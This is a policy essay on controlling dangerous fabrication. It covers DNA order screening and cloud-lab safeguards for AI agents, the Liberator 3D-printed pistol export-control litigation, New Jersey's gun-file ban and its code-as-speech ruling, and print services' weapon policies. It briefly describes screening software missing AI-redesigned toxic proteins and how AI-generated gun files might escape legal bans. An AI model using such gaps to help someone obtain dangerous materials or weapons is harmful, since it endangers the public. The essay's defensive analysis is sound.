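*Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes order screening as central to biosecurity policy in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand. The United States has relied mainly on conditions attached to research grants. Under a 2024 framework from the White House science office, federally funded scientists were to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. An executive order in May 2025 gave the office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. That July, the government's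 AI Action Plan called for enforcing screening rather than relying on companies' own assurances, and for companies to have a way to share information about suspicious customers.

In October 2024 the UK government issued voluntary guidance that asks companies to screen both orders and customers. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require screening in the EU. Elsewhere, many companies have no explicit duty to screen, particularly in low- and middle-income countries. Zakaria and colleagues attribute this partly to national policies that don't yet cover screening. A customer turned away by one company can still try another in one of these countries.

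Test orders have found serious gaps in the screening of DNA orders, even though policy there is well developed. In a test made public in 2024, researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, asked 38 companies for DNA that should have raised concern, and 36 sent it. Regular test orders by outsiders would show which companies screen properly, and companies would have more reason to do so if failing a test lost them their government-funded customers.

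In a Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in 2025, Wittmann and colleagues found that the software used to screen DNA orders missed some harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. They worked with the software's makers on updates before publishing, and the updated tools caught an average of 97% of the designs most likely to work. This is encouraging because the makers could fix the fault centrally, without waiting for each DNA company to discover it.

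Checking customers takes staff time, which AI could reduce. Acelas and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 41 customer profiles, each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to databases of publications and sanctions, passed 90% of the verification tasks, compared with about 80% for human screeners. The cost per customer fell from $14.04 to $1.18, including a person's review of the AI's report. But the tasks mostly involved gathering and verifying information, so a 90% pass rate doesn't mean a company would catch 90% of its dangerous customers.

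### Extending the checks to cloud labs

DNA screening covers only some of what cloud labs do. GPT-5, for example, varied the chemicals in its mixtures and didn't need new DNA for each design. When a lab buys DNA for its customers, the DNA company may see only the lab's name, so the lab should either screen those customers itself or pass on their details.

*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the barriers to bioterrorism will fall faster as AI and biotechnology advance together. RAND has proposed nine measures against this threat, which Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarises. They would restrict access to dangerous information and weapon materials, monitor for early signs of misuse and deter attackers, partly through better public-health preparation. Some of the biological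 tools and datasets that RAND wants to protect also contribute to new medicines, so badly chosen restrictions could harm drug development. Restricting materials looks more practical in a cloud lab than in most places, because the lab holds the stock. Ginkgo's software already rejected any mixture with an unlisted ingredient, and a lab could use the same mechanism to block dangerous combinations.

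A more detailed proposal, *Know Your Scientist* (2026), borrows from banks' rules against money laundering. It argues that filtering an AI model's answers works poorly for biology, because nobody can yet predict reliably what a new sequence will do. Research institutions would instead be responsible for vetting and vouching for their own scientists. Software would compare sequences generated by AI tools with known ones, and customers would be monitored for behaviour that doesn't fit their declared research. The proposal concerns people who use AI models for biology, but cloud labs could adopt most of it.

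Vouching is probably the most valuable part for a cloud lab, because it gives an institution that knows the customer a reason to care about what they order. Independent researchers and new companies, who are among those with the most to gain from renting a lab, could find it hard to get someone to vouch for them. A lab could start them on a limited range of services and widen it as they build a record.

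Labs will need to monitor AI agents somewhat differently from human customers. In its first round, GPT-5 designed 7,502 mixtures that the lab then tested, which would be very unusual for a human customer. Alarms based on human habits would flag nearly every agent, and staff would soon ignore the alarms. It would help to ask at registration whether an agent will use the account and which person is responsible for it. The lab could then compare the agent's orders with that person's stated project.

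At a hackathon, Gault built a prototype that examines a cloud-lab protocol as a whole. It traces how materials pass from one step to the next, applies a set of fixed rules and lists any rule the protocol triggers, with the reason. An optional language model can comment on the findings but can't overrule them without the report showing it. Gault's next steps would be to link protocols to user accounts and keep permanent records, so that a reviewer could look at a customer's earlier experiments as well as the latest one.

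## The Liberator pistol files and United States export control

A cloud lab can refuse an experiment because the customer needs the lab to run it, but someone with a 3D printer at home can make a part without any company's help. The first people who tried to stop printed guns therefore targeted the design files. The best-known attempt began in 2013, when the US government used the law on weapons exports to make a small Texas group take a pistol design off its website. The resulting legal dispute lasted until 2021.

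### Thingiverse, DEFCAD and the Liberator

The first to act was a private company, the printer maker MakerBot. In December 2012, days after the Sandy Hook school shooting in Connecticut, it removed most of the gun parts from Thingiverse, its free library of printable designs. Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, and Ashley Tyson then launched DEFCAD, a site that specialised in hosting the files, so people could still find them. Submissions grew quickly, and by March 2013 the founders were planning a search engine for printable designs of every kind.

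Wilson's organisation, Defense Distributed, released the files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic, in May 2013. Several police agencies tested the pistol and found that it worked and that it could injure the person firing it as well as the target, according to *Investigating the availability of 3D-printed firearm designs on the clear web* (Schaufelbühl, Szwed and colleagues, 2023).

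People downloaded the Liberator files more than 100,000 times in two days. The International Business Times reported that the Liberator was ten times as popular as any gun part the group had released before, and that most downloads came from the United States, followed by Spain. But the download count is a poor guide to how many people made the gun. Business Insider's *There's Potentially 100,000 People Now Printing Out Their Own Handguns* treats every download as a person with a printer, though many of the people downloading were probably just curious. The count also leaves out copies that people shared through other sites, which nobody tracked.

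### Why posting a file could count as an export

Within days, the State Department wrote to Defense Distributed about ten of the files on DEFCAD, including the Liberator, and asked the group to apply for formal rulings on whether export controls covered them. Until then, the group "should treat the above technical data as ITAR-controlled", according to a passage of the letter quoted on the gun-news site The Truth About Guns. ITAR, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, is the State Department's set of rules on exporting weapons.

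Export law gave the government power over the information in the pistol files, even though an American had put them on an American website. Americans can usually make a gun for their own use legally, so the government had no obvious objection to the pistol itself. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the president can designate weapons as "defense articles" and regulate their import and export. The State Department keeps the resulting list, the US Munitions List, and its rules also cover technical data about the weapons on it.

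Under those rules, data can be exported without leaving the country. The letter, reproduced in TCT Magazine's *The Liberator de liberated Cody Wilson ordered to take gun down*, explains that disclosing technical data to a foreign person is an export "whether in the United States or abroad". An engineer in Texas who shows a controlled drawing to a foreign colleague in the same office has exported it. The department regarded posting the drawing on a public website as an export too, since foreigners can read the site.

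Burns (2013), an export lawyer, noticed that officials were less certain than their letter made them look. They had asked for an application to settle whether the rules covered the files, when they could have ordered the files' removal and threatened to prosecute. He also thought the government was too late to "stuff all that toothpaste back in the tube".

### The lawsuits

Defense Distributed took its files down and, in 2015, sued the State Department. It argued that the department had violated its rights to free speech, to bear arms and to due process. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would let it publish while the case continued. A district court in Texas refused in August 2015, an appeals court upheld the refusal in 2016, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2018. None of these decisions settled whether the files were protected speech.

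The government then abandoned the case, although it had won at every stage so far. In April 2018 it was still arguing that printed weapons posed "unique threats to world peace", but it agreed to settle later that month, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019). The State Department agreed to change the Munitions List temporarily so that Defense Distributed could release the files, and to give the group a letter authorising publication. The group also received almost $40,000. A State Department spokesperson later said that the Justice Department had expected to lose on free-speech grounds.

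Eight states and the District of Columbia sued to stop the settlement, arguing that the department had changed the list without proper notice. Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle blocked the release on 31 July 2018, the day before it was due. His order didn't stop other people from posting gun files. That December, The Washington Times (2018) reported on one of them, Brandon Combs, whose site offered the files free. The site had received thousands of visitors in a month, but Combs didn't track downloads.

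In January 2020 the government tried again, this time through the ordinary rulemaking process. The State Department took most non-military guns off the Munitions List, and the Commerce Department took over their export controls. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia objected, and in March a judge kept the files for printed guns under the State Department's rules. An appeals court overturned that order in April 2021, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing this kind of decision. The judges didn't rely on free speech, as the libertarian magazine Reason pointed out. Control of the files passed to Commerce on 26 May 2021, according to the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021). The State Department kept control of files for machine guns, silencers and the largest magazines.

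The states had argued that the move would "effectively deregulate" the files, a phrase quoted in *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation* by Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws. That was a reasonable reading of Commerce's original proposal in 2018. Commerce usually doesn't control information that has been published, including on the internet, so under the proposal anyone could have removed a gun file from control by posting it. Many members of the public objected, and Commerce made gun files an exception to this practice before the rule became final. In *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs Commerce's export controls, explained that it thought printed guns had little military value but worried that untraceable copies would help traffickers and terrorists abroad.

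### What the rule requires today

The exception keeps certain gun files under export control even after somebody has posted them on the internet. It applies to a file that is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment, and that the equipment can use to make a complete gun or its frame or receiver, the part that US law treats as the gun itself. The exception was still in force in August 2026, according to *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, a continuously updated but unofficial online version of the federal regulations.

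The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs Commerce Category I-III Firearms Rule* (2021) applies the phrase "ready for insertion" to some design files as well as machine files, even though design files must first go through other software. A design file counts if software can turn it into working machine instructions with little or no further input from the user. Slicing software does this for many printable designs, so changing the file format usually won't take a gun design outside the rule. Anyone who is unsure can ask the bureau for a ruling.

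Anyone who wants to post a file covered by the rule needs a licence first. According to the bureau's guidance, none of the usual exemptions apply and the bureau reviews applications under a "policy of denial", its strictest standard, because an open website is available everywhere, including in embargoed countries. Files that were already online when the rule took effect also need a licence, however many people have downloaded them. If the bureau licensed one person to post a file, anyone who wanted to repost it would need a separate licence.

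A publisher can avoid the worldwide ban by limiting downloads to people it knows are in the United States or Canada and are citizens of either country or permanent US residents. It must also exclude people on the government's restricted lists. Asking visitors to confirm that they qualify is not enough. Emailing a controlled file to a foreigner generally requires a licence too, even if the sender and recipient are both in the United States. Each violation carries a maximum criminal penalty of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. In 2021 the bureau could also impose a civil penalty of up to $308,901 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

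Under the rule, Americans can still discuss and develop gun designs within the United States and give each other the files by hand or by post, provided no foreigner receives them. Books and magazines on making guns are unaffected. The rule doesn't restrict making or owning a gun either, because the bureau has no authority over that. Some states have gone further, including New Jersey, which made sharing such files a crime. Because the rule depends on what somebody posts, a user whose AI agent uploaded a gun file to a public site would presumably need the same licence as one who uploaded it personally.

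The bureau defends the distinction between files and books by arguing that the files are "functional", because they can make a machine produce a gun, and that restricting them therefore doesn't violate the right to free speech. Opponents reply that a file is a set of instructions, much like a manual. Both descriptions are accurate, so the dispute is about which one should matter in law. The federal litigation over the Liberator didn't resolve that question, though a 2026 ruling on New Jersey's law addressed it.

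The rule has so far stayed in force through changes of government. In 2024 the Biden administration tightened export controls on guns and widened the list of weapons the file rule covers. Under President Trump, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2025) undid most of that tightening, but kept the new weapon categories and didn't change the part of the regulations that contains the file rule. It also restored the pre-May 2024 licensing policy, so the 2021 guidance probably still describes well how the bureau would treat an application.

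### What happened to the publisher and to the copies

The State Department's demand, backed by the threat of prosecution, had its clearest effect on Defense Distributed. Its free public file library, DEFCAD, was offline for most of the next seven years, returning briefly in 2018. When it reopened in March 2020, it charged $50 and checked that users were in the United States and were citizens or legal residents. AmmoLand's *DEFCAD Makes 3D Gun Files Public as 9th Circuit Kills Injunction* (2021) suggests that the site dropped its restrictions after the states lost in court. But Schaufelbühl, Szwed and colleagues, who worked in Switzerland and collected data from early 2021 to April 2023, couldn't download its files because the site blocked foreign visitors, charged for access and asked for a US social security number.

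Other established companies cooperated. Defense Distributed had put the Liberator files on Mega, a file-hosting service in New Zealand, and Mega deleted them. According to NBR's *Mega deletes 3D printer gun file*, Mega's chief executive was willing to help identify the people who had downloaded them if a court required it.

The demand did little to stop the files from spreading. A large file-sharing site publicly refused to remove the Liberator. Ten years later, Schaufelbühl and colleagues found files for the original pistol or one of its variants in more than ten places online, with over 70 entries in all. Sites and accounts often disappeared during their research, but the files tended to reappear elsewhere because so many people held copies.

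Their study is the best available measure of how many designs came later. They searched the ordinary web, but not the dark web, and recorded 2,133 entries for printed guns on seven websites. Many were duplicates or decorative variations, leaving around 1,000 distinct designs. Only 270 entries were for guns printed almost entirely in plastic, like the Liberator. Most of the rest, 1,544, were for printed frames or receivers that people combine with ordinary gun parts. Publishing had increased sharply since 2019. By then loose groups of designers, many using pseudonyms, were testing and improving each other's work before release. The State Department had been able to write to Defense Distributed because it had a public founder and a website. Officials have no such point of contact for a scattered group, and members outside the United States may have little reason to fear an American prosecution.

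The researchers counted files, and an available file may have few users. In *The availability and purchase of digital firearms products among online Australians*, a survey of 9,951 Australian adults in late 2024, only 2.4% had seen digital gun products, a category that includes printing files, for sale on the public internet, and 0.9% had seen them for sale on the dark web. The survey also found that 1.1% had bought or traded such products or knew someone who had, but this can't be read as the share of buyers because several respondents might know the same person. The survey asked about products for sale, so it provides little evidence about free files.

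### Is removal worth attempting?

The argument that removing the files is futile rests mostly on the surviving copies. The government used similar reasoning in 2020, when Commerce reorganised its weapons controls and stopped requiring licences for most information about making bayonets, because the information was so widely known that controls were unlikely to work. A critic could fairly ask why a pistol design that people had downloaded 100,000 times was different. One difference is that a printer does much of the work of making a plastic part, while someone with a bayonet manual still has to make the bayonet.

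Supporters of removal can reply that the figure of 100,000 downloads is often misused. Those downloads took place before the State Department's demand, so they show that it came too late, but not what it achieved afterwards. Nobody knows how many more people would have downloaded the Liberator if a free, well-publicised site had stayed open. The files seem to have become less convenient to find. 3Dnatives (2017), a 3D-printing news site, reported that researchers at RAND Europe and the University of Manchester had found gun designs selling on the dark web for as little as $12. Some buyers may have wanted secrecy, but others were perhaps paying because they hadn't found the files free.

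Thingiverse's experience suggests that a removal policy also needs regular enforcement. The Swiss researchers found just one gun on the site in more than two years, and Thingiverse later removed it. But ABC News' *Digital design firm agrees to block 3D guns* (July 2025) reported that New York investigators had found an "alarming number" of weapon files there. Users may have added them after the study ended, or the researchers may have missed some because they found most of their sources through gun enthusiasts' forums and social media. After a letter from the Manhattan district attorney, Thingiverse began using software to find and delete gun files quickly.

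Crime figures can't settle the argument. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, 2024) examined 186 cases involving printed guns and found a marked rise since 2021. Over the same years designs became more reliable and good printers became cheap, so the rise doesn't show how many cases there would have been without legal pressure on publishers. But it is hard to believe, given the rise, that export control kept the files from people determined to get them. It more plausibly stopped people who would print a gun if a well-known site offered the file in a few clicks but wouldn't look for it elsewhere, though nobody has measured how many such people there are.

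## New Jersey's ban on sharing gun-printing files

Federal export controls let Americans share gun files with each other as long as no foreigner receives them. New Jersey wanted to keep the files from its own residents, whoever sent them, and in November 2018 it made sharing them a crime. Defense Distributed has been fighting the state in court since the summer of 2018. In February 2026, an appeals court ruled in the case on when computer code counts as speech.

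### What the law forbids

The law's printing ban makes it a crime to use a 3D printer to make a gun, a receiver, a magazine or another gun component without being registered or licensed in New Jersey as a manufacturer. Its sharing ban makes it a crime to distribute digital instructions for printing those things to anyone in the state who lacks that status. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) reproduces the full text, which defines some terms broadly. A "three-dimensional printer" is any computer-driven machine that can produce an object from a digital model, which seems to include CNC machine tools. "Distribute" includes selling, lending, publishing, displaying or advertising, with or without payment, and attempting to do so also counts.

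The ban can apply to a sender anywhere. Edwards (2026) points out in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that the host of a server in Texas, or even overseas, could face charges if someone in New Jersey downloads a file from it.

New Jersey's ban covers more objects than the federal file rule, which applies only to files for a complete gun or its frame or receiver. The ban also applies to files that are not ready for a machine. But it covers only instructions in the form of a digital model, which excludes a printed manual or a text file about gun law.

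Defense Distributed argued that the ban was too vague because it covers files that "may be used" to program a printer, and a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that whether the ban covers a file depends on what the file can do, regardless of the recipient's skill, and that juries routinely decide such technical questions.

### How Defense Distributed changed its practice

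In July 2018, before the legislature acted, the state's attorney general sent Defense Distributed a letter threatening to sue it under New Jersey's public nuisance and negligence laws unless it stopped publishing gun files for use by the state's residents. He also urged its internet providers to drop it, according to Blackman and Flores. The files were offline by 31 July, the day the Seattle judge blocked their release in the export-control case, so it is hard to tell how much effect the letter had by itself.

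Defense Distributed's *Appendix Volume 2 of 2* (2026), which reprints the company's 2023 complaint, describes changes in how the company distributed its files. From August to November 2018, it took orders on its website and mailed customers the files on USB drives and memory cards instead of offering free downloads. When it returned to online distribution in March 2020, it encrypted the transfers. It checks that visitors are in the United States and now also refuses anyone in New Jersey who lacks a federal firearms licence.

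That screen doesn't quite match the law, which exempts people registered or licensed with the state as manufacturers. Somebody could hold a federal licence, perhaps as a dealer, without having that status.

According to the complaint, the company distributes files in this way only because of the actions of New Jersey and the State Department, and will return to free, unscreened downloads as soon as that is legal. This is good evidence that legal pressure changed how one publisher behaves. The pressure did not reduce what the company offers to everybody else, and by May 2023 it had published at least 16,354 files under the new system.

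The ban probably did little to keep the files out of New Jersey either. According to the complaint, many other people's websites host copies of the company's older files, and a simple Google search will find them. Defense Distributed has an interest in portraying the ban as futile, but the Swiss study of gun files online supports the company on this point.

### When computer code counts as speech

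Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued in Texas in July 2018. The parties then spent years arguing about where the case belonged. A Texas judge sent it to New Jersey in 2021. The appeals court that covers Texas ruled that the transfer was a mistake and had the judge ask for the case back, but the New Jersey court refused to return it. A New Jersey judge dismissed the complaint in September 2023, and the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, affirmed the dismissal on 12 February 2026.

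Krause's opinion for the court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) depends on a distinction between what the First Amendment covers and what it protects. If the amendment doesn't cover an activity, a state can restrict it without having to justify the restriction on free-speech grounds. If the amendment does cover it, a court must decide whether the state's reasons are good enough, and the state may still win.

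About 25 years earlier, other appeals courts had considered whether computer code is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption code he had written to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, the version of a program that people can read, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another court treated code as speech when one programmer uses it to communicate with another, but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs because the ban targeted what the program did.

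Krause agrees that code can be speech but not that it always is. She thinks the comparison with a musical score fails because playing music is always expressive, whereas code can do a job without expressing anything. She also argues that an action doesn't become speech just because someone could learn from it. In an example she takes from the law professor Orin Kerr, robbing a bank would be an excellent way to teach bank robbery, but that wouldn't make it speech. Her closest comparison is with pilots' charts, which are full of information. Courts have held that the First Amendment doesn't cover them because a pilot uses a chart much like a compass.

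Anyone who claims protection for code must therefore show that the use of it that the law restricts communicates ideas. "Purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent" is not covered. To decide which kind of code is at issue, a court should consider:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether people can read it
- how people use it in practice
- who is communicating, and with whom
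- what the code is for
- what it communicates, if anything.

On this test, the same file might count as speech in one setting and not in another. A designer who sends the file to a colleague to discuss the model's shape seems to have a reasonable claim that it is speech, while a customer who sends it straight to a printer without looking at it has a much weaker one.

The court never applied the test to the Liberator because the complaint contained too few facts. It mentioned "files concerning" the pistol without explaining what was in them. Krause observes that they might have contained the pistol's history, which the law doesn't restrict. The complaint also listed file formats without identifying which were design files and which were ready for a machine. It asserted, without supporting facts, that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value. The judge in New Jersey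 had explained what was missing and given the plaintiffs a chance to add it, but they chose not to change the complaint.

### What the court left open

The court did not decide whether the gun files are speech or, if they are, whether New Jersey could justify restricting them. It also did not consider the objections that the law censors publications in advance and is too broad. Krause acknowledges that design and machine files may not fit neatly into the categories that courts developed for ordinary programs, and leaves that problem for a better-documented case.

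The plaintiffs also argued that the right to bear arms includes a right to make guns at home. The court didn't rule on that either. None of them had alleged that the law had stopped them from printing a gun, so the court held that they had no standing to raise the issue.

Both sides have overstated the ruling a little. The title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) goes too far, because the court lacked the facts to assess the constitutional objection and so didn't reject it. The plaintiffs' account, in the Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), attributes the dismissal largely to legal technicalities and gaps in the record. That fairly describes why they lost, but the new test is more than a technicality, because future publishers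 in the Third Circuit will have to meet it. The court declined in April to reconsider, as Knapp reported in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (2026).

### The appeal to the Supreme Court

Blackman and Flores, who represent Defense Distributed and the foundation, asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to take the case. They accept that a file's practical uses may give the government a reason to regulate it, but argue that courts should weigh those uses only after treating the file as speech. Courts already handle threats and incitement this way. A threat can frighten its target and disrupt their life, but judges still treat it as speech and ask when the Constitution allows the state to punish it.

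The petition also argues that the Third Circuit asks too much of plaintiffs by requiring them to describe the technology in detail, and explain who uses it and why, before any evidence has been gathered. Blackman and Flores think this is especially unfair to people working with unfamiliar kinds of files. But Defense Distributed's business is publishing these files, and it could presumably have explained what was in them, so its case is a poor example of the problem.

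Their argument about the files themselves is stronger. A design file does nothing until somebody chooses a material, prepares the design, runs a machine and finishes the part. In the petition, they stress how much human judgement this takes, which would make the file more like a blueprint than a program. The court in *Corley* held that a brief human action, such as a click, doesn't turn a working program into speech, but making a gun takes far more than a click. The comparison with a blueprint could weaken as software does more of the work, because an agent that can prepare a design and start a print leaves its user with fewer decisions.

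The dispute matters because it determines whether New Jersey must ever show that its ban works. Courts usually apply an intermediate test to code that counts as speech but also performs a function. The state would need an important aim and could not restrict much more speech than that aim required. Under this test, a judge might well ask what the ban achieves if residents can find the same files with a search engine. The question need not arise if the files aren't speech. It hasn't arisen so far because the case was dismissed on the complaint, before either side had to produce evidence about printed guns in New Jersey. Even if the plaintiffs win at the Supreme Court, they could lose later, since the court in *Corley* treated code as speech and still upheld the ban in that case.

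New Jersey at first declined to respond to the petition. On 24 September the Supreme Court asked it to respond. Such a request requires the interest of only one justice, according to Edwards. The state filed its opposition on 25 November. As of 2 December the justices had not decided whether to hear the case, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026).

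### From sharing files to possessing them

New Jersey has extended its controls to people who keep gun-printing files, not only those who share them. In September 2024 the State Commission of Investigation recommended making possession a crime. An early bill would have punished it with three to five years in prison, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The legislature later chose a narrower approach. The Senate's amended version applies to an unlicensed person who knowingly possesses the instructions and intends to make a gun or gun part, according to the New Jersey Senate Law and Public Safety Committee's *Statement to Senate, No. 3894* (2025). The maximum sentence is 18 months. The Assembly's version became law on 12 January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Establishes crime of possessing digital instructions to illegally manufacture firearms*.

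NRA-ILA (2025), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, objected that the bill would punish people who had the files without knowing it. That would be a serious flaw, since a file can arrive in a large download that nobody has looked through. The Senate's amendments address this by requiring both knowledge and intent. These requirements also limit what the law can do. Prosecutors will seldom learn what is on someone's computer before they have another reason to search it, so they will probably use the offence mostly as an extra charge against people already suspected of making guns.

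California has taken distributors of gun files to court, and the New Jersey ruling is already influencing litigation elsewhere. Two weeks after the ruling, a federal judge in Florida considered a free-speech claim in *CTRLPew LLC v. Chiu*. Blackman and Flores report that the judge found the Third Circuit's reasoning persuasive, adopted its list of factors and refused temporary relief because the pleadings again contained too few facts. Publishers can file more detailed complaints, so these early defeats don't show how a well-prepared case would end.

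These measures are too recent for crime figures to show much effect. A letter was enough for Thingiverse, which was willing to cooperate. A lawsuit is more useful against a publisher that refuses, but it takes years and may affect only that publisher.

### Designs that an AI model generates

The legislature wrote the sharing ban with websites in mind, where one publisher offers the same file to many people. An AI model could instead create a new design for a single user. The law doesn't mention AI, so readers have to infer from its wording whether it covers such a design, and a court might reach a different conclusion.

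Suppose someone in New Jersey asks an AI company's online service for a printable gun part and receives a design file. The file is a digital model that can be used to program a printer, and the law doesn't require it to be a copy of an existing design. The AI is not a person who can commit a crime, but the company that runs it might be said to "provide" or "deliver" the file, and both words appear in the law's definition of distributing. The ban therefore seems to cover this case. A prosecutor would find it harder to show that the company was to blame if it had tried to prevent such requests and didn't know that one had succeeded. A written answer about the same part would probably fall outside the ban if it included no digital model.

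The ban is hard to apply when the user runs an openly downloadable AI model on their own computer, because nobody sends the user a gun file. The definition of "distribute" includes "manufacture", so a prosecutor might argue that creating a file is enough. But the offence still requires distribution to a person in New Jersey, and it would be a stretch to say that users distribute files to themselves. The developer distributed the AI model, but that is a general program and not the design of a gun. The possession law could apply to the user if they knowingly kept the file and meant to print it, and the printing ban would apply if they printed it.

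If an agent orders the part by sending the file to a New Jersey machine shop that isn't registered as a gun manufacturer, the user may have distributed the file to the shop. The user could then be guilty even if the design was meant only for the user and the shop refused the job. The shop could also commit a crime by making the part, since the law's definition of a printer seems to include the shop's machines. The sharing ban doesn't apply if the shop is in another state. The outcome would then depend on that state's laws and on whether the shop checks its orders.

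A free-speech defence looks weak for a file that passes from an AI model to a machine without anyone reading it. Under Krause's factors, such a file may have no human audience and no purpose except to make the object. A researcher who asked for a design in order to study or criticise it would have a better argument, but would need to explain that purpose in more detail than Defense Distributed did.

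## Print services that refuse weapon orders

A print service or machine shop can refuse to make a gun part even where the customer may legally own the design. Many do, and some have their own legal reasons. FacFox's *Legal explanation of our policy to prohibit orders of weapon* (2023) gives the American federal rule that people don't need a licence to make a gun solely for personal use, but do need one to make guns for sale or distribution. A company that prints a gun for a paying customer is presumably making it for sale, so a job that would be legal on the customer's own printer could be a crime for the company.

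Some manufacturers get the licence. Smith Metal Products, which moulds metal parts for other firms, announced that it had received one for subcontracting work on gun and military components. A legitimate gun company can therefore use a licensed manufacturer, and loses little when a general print service refuses all gun work.

### Where the services draw the line

Sculpteo, a French print service, refuses to print any guns or gun parts. Lucie_Sculpteo (2018) explained the policy in *Why we don't 3D print guns at Sculpteo*, published on the company's blog the day after the Seattle judge blocked the release of Defense Distributed's files. Sculpteo didn't want its name associated with weapons, and it worried that untraceable guns would reach people who couldn't pass a background check. Lucie_Sculpteo also wrongly claims that owning a firearm is "strictly illegal" in France, where licensed hunters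 and sport shooters can own guns, but the other reasons don't depend on French law.

The Belgian company Materialise won't quote for or produce firearms, their components or any other model intended for the weapons industry, according to its *What type of 3D parts are prohibited from being printed*. This would rule out weapon orders from licensed arms manufacturers too. Materialise also refuses to print working keys and skimming devices, which criminals use to copy bank cards.

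A broad rule can still leave customers unsure what it covers. In *Question regarding unclear content policy*, a customer of i.materialise, the company's service for individuals, asked whether it would make two parts for an airsoft gun, which fires plastic pellets. The policy mentioned firearms and the weapons industry but not airsoft. The customer offered to describe the design in more detail and argued that the parts alone didn't resemble a weapon. That may well have been true, but it was weak evidence that the parts were harmless, because some parts of a real gun don't resemble a weapon either.

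Shapeways, long one of the best-known print services, had an early policy that let it refuse anything that resembled a weapon or a weapon accessory, except miniatures of up to 10 cm (*Content Policy and Notice Takedown Procedure Archive V2*). The company later replaced this with a list of what it would and wouldn't make. Weinberg explained in *SW Policy Update Post* that the new rules were meant to give designers more flexibility, and that the remaining bans were largely based on laws against making, selling or possessing the items.

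Shapeways' *Content Policy and Notice Takedown Procedure* (2021) allowed external accessories such as scopes, mounts and tripods. It prohibited anything a gun needs "to load and fire a projectile safely", along with magazines, silencers and conversion kits. Reviewers applying this rule needed some understanding of how a part worked, whereas the early rule only required them to decide whether an object looked like part of a weapon. For example, Shapeways would make a plain grip but not one that also held the magazine. Appearance still mattered for whole guns, because the company refused realistic replicas as well as working weapons.

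The services disagree most about things that aren't guns. Shapeways made knives and most swords, but no metal sword longer than 50 cm. The University of Central Florida's machine shop bars all knives, blades and firearm parts, according to its *Forms & Policies*. FacFox, which has factories in China, won't make parts for paintball guns or even toy guns that fire foam darts. Chinese law prohibits imitation guns as well as unlicensed real ones, and an object can count as an imitation because of its shape, colour and length.

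Ricoh 3D, a British print service, refuses firearms, other weapons, explosive devices and components of any of these. Under its *Prohibited Items*, the customer remains the "legal producer and manufacturer" and must make sure the design is safe and legal both where they are and where the part will end up. The customer must also promise that the item couldn't be used to create a risk to anyone's health or safety, a condition so broad that, read literally, it would exclude even a kitchen knife. Such promises may help Ricoh in a legal dispute, but a customer who intends harm can make them too, so they do little to stop a dangerous order and Ricoh still has to use its right to refuse.

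### Xometry's rules on weapons and exports

The manufacturing marketplace Xometry has different terms for weapon orders in different regions. Under Xometry UK's *Terms and Conditions of Sale*, an order that relates "in any way" to weapons or their parts doesn't create a contract unless the company has agreed otherwise in writing. Xometry Europe's *Terms and Conditions* exclude weapon orders unless the customer has separately contacted the company about them. Both allow legitimate weapons work, but the customer has to raise the subject. Xometry's American site refers customers who ask whether it can make firearms to a separate firearms policy, according to Xometry's *Getting a Quote*.

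Xometry has a more detailed procedure for export-controlled work, which includes many military and aerospace parts. The relevant American rules are the State Department's ITAR and the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Customers are supposed to select an export-control option when they order. If a customer doesn't, but the drawing, specifications or purchase order contains wording about export restrictions, Xometry pauses the project regardless of where the part was to be made, according to its *Drawing Discrepancies in ITAR, EAR, and CUI*.

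Staff next ask a responsible person at the customer's company for an email that either gives the part's export classification or confirms that the part isn't controlled. If the wording suggests that sharing the drawing might need government permission, Xometry also wants written consent before it shows the drawing to a supplier. Staff treat doubtful projects as ITAR work. Xometry never gives projects clearly marked as ITAR to suppliers outside its ITAR network, but it can send parts in EAR99, the least restricted EAR category, to suppliers anywhere in the world.

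This procedure shows that a large marketplace can stop an order and question the customer while still offering instant quotes. But only what the customer has declared or written triggers it. Xometry often sees drawings with vague standard wording, such as a warning that the document "may contain" controlled data, which delays orders even when the part is harmless. A drawing without such wording doesn't trigger the procedure, whatever the part's shape. The procedure is therefore much better at catching an aerospace buyer who forgot to select an option than a customer who is hiding something.

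Xometry Europe can show an order's drawings to its partner shops, but it doesn't give them the customer's name, address or country without a separate agreement. This protects customers' business secrets, but it also means Xometry is the only company that knows both the customer and the design. Xometry is therefore in the best position to judge the order, although its staff may never handle the part.

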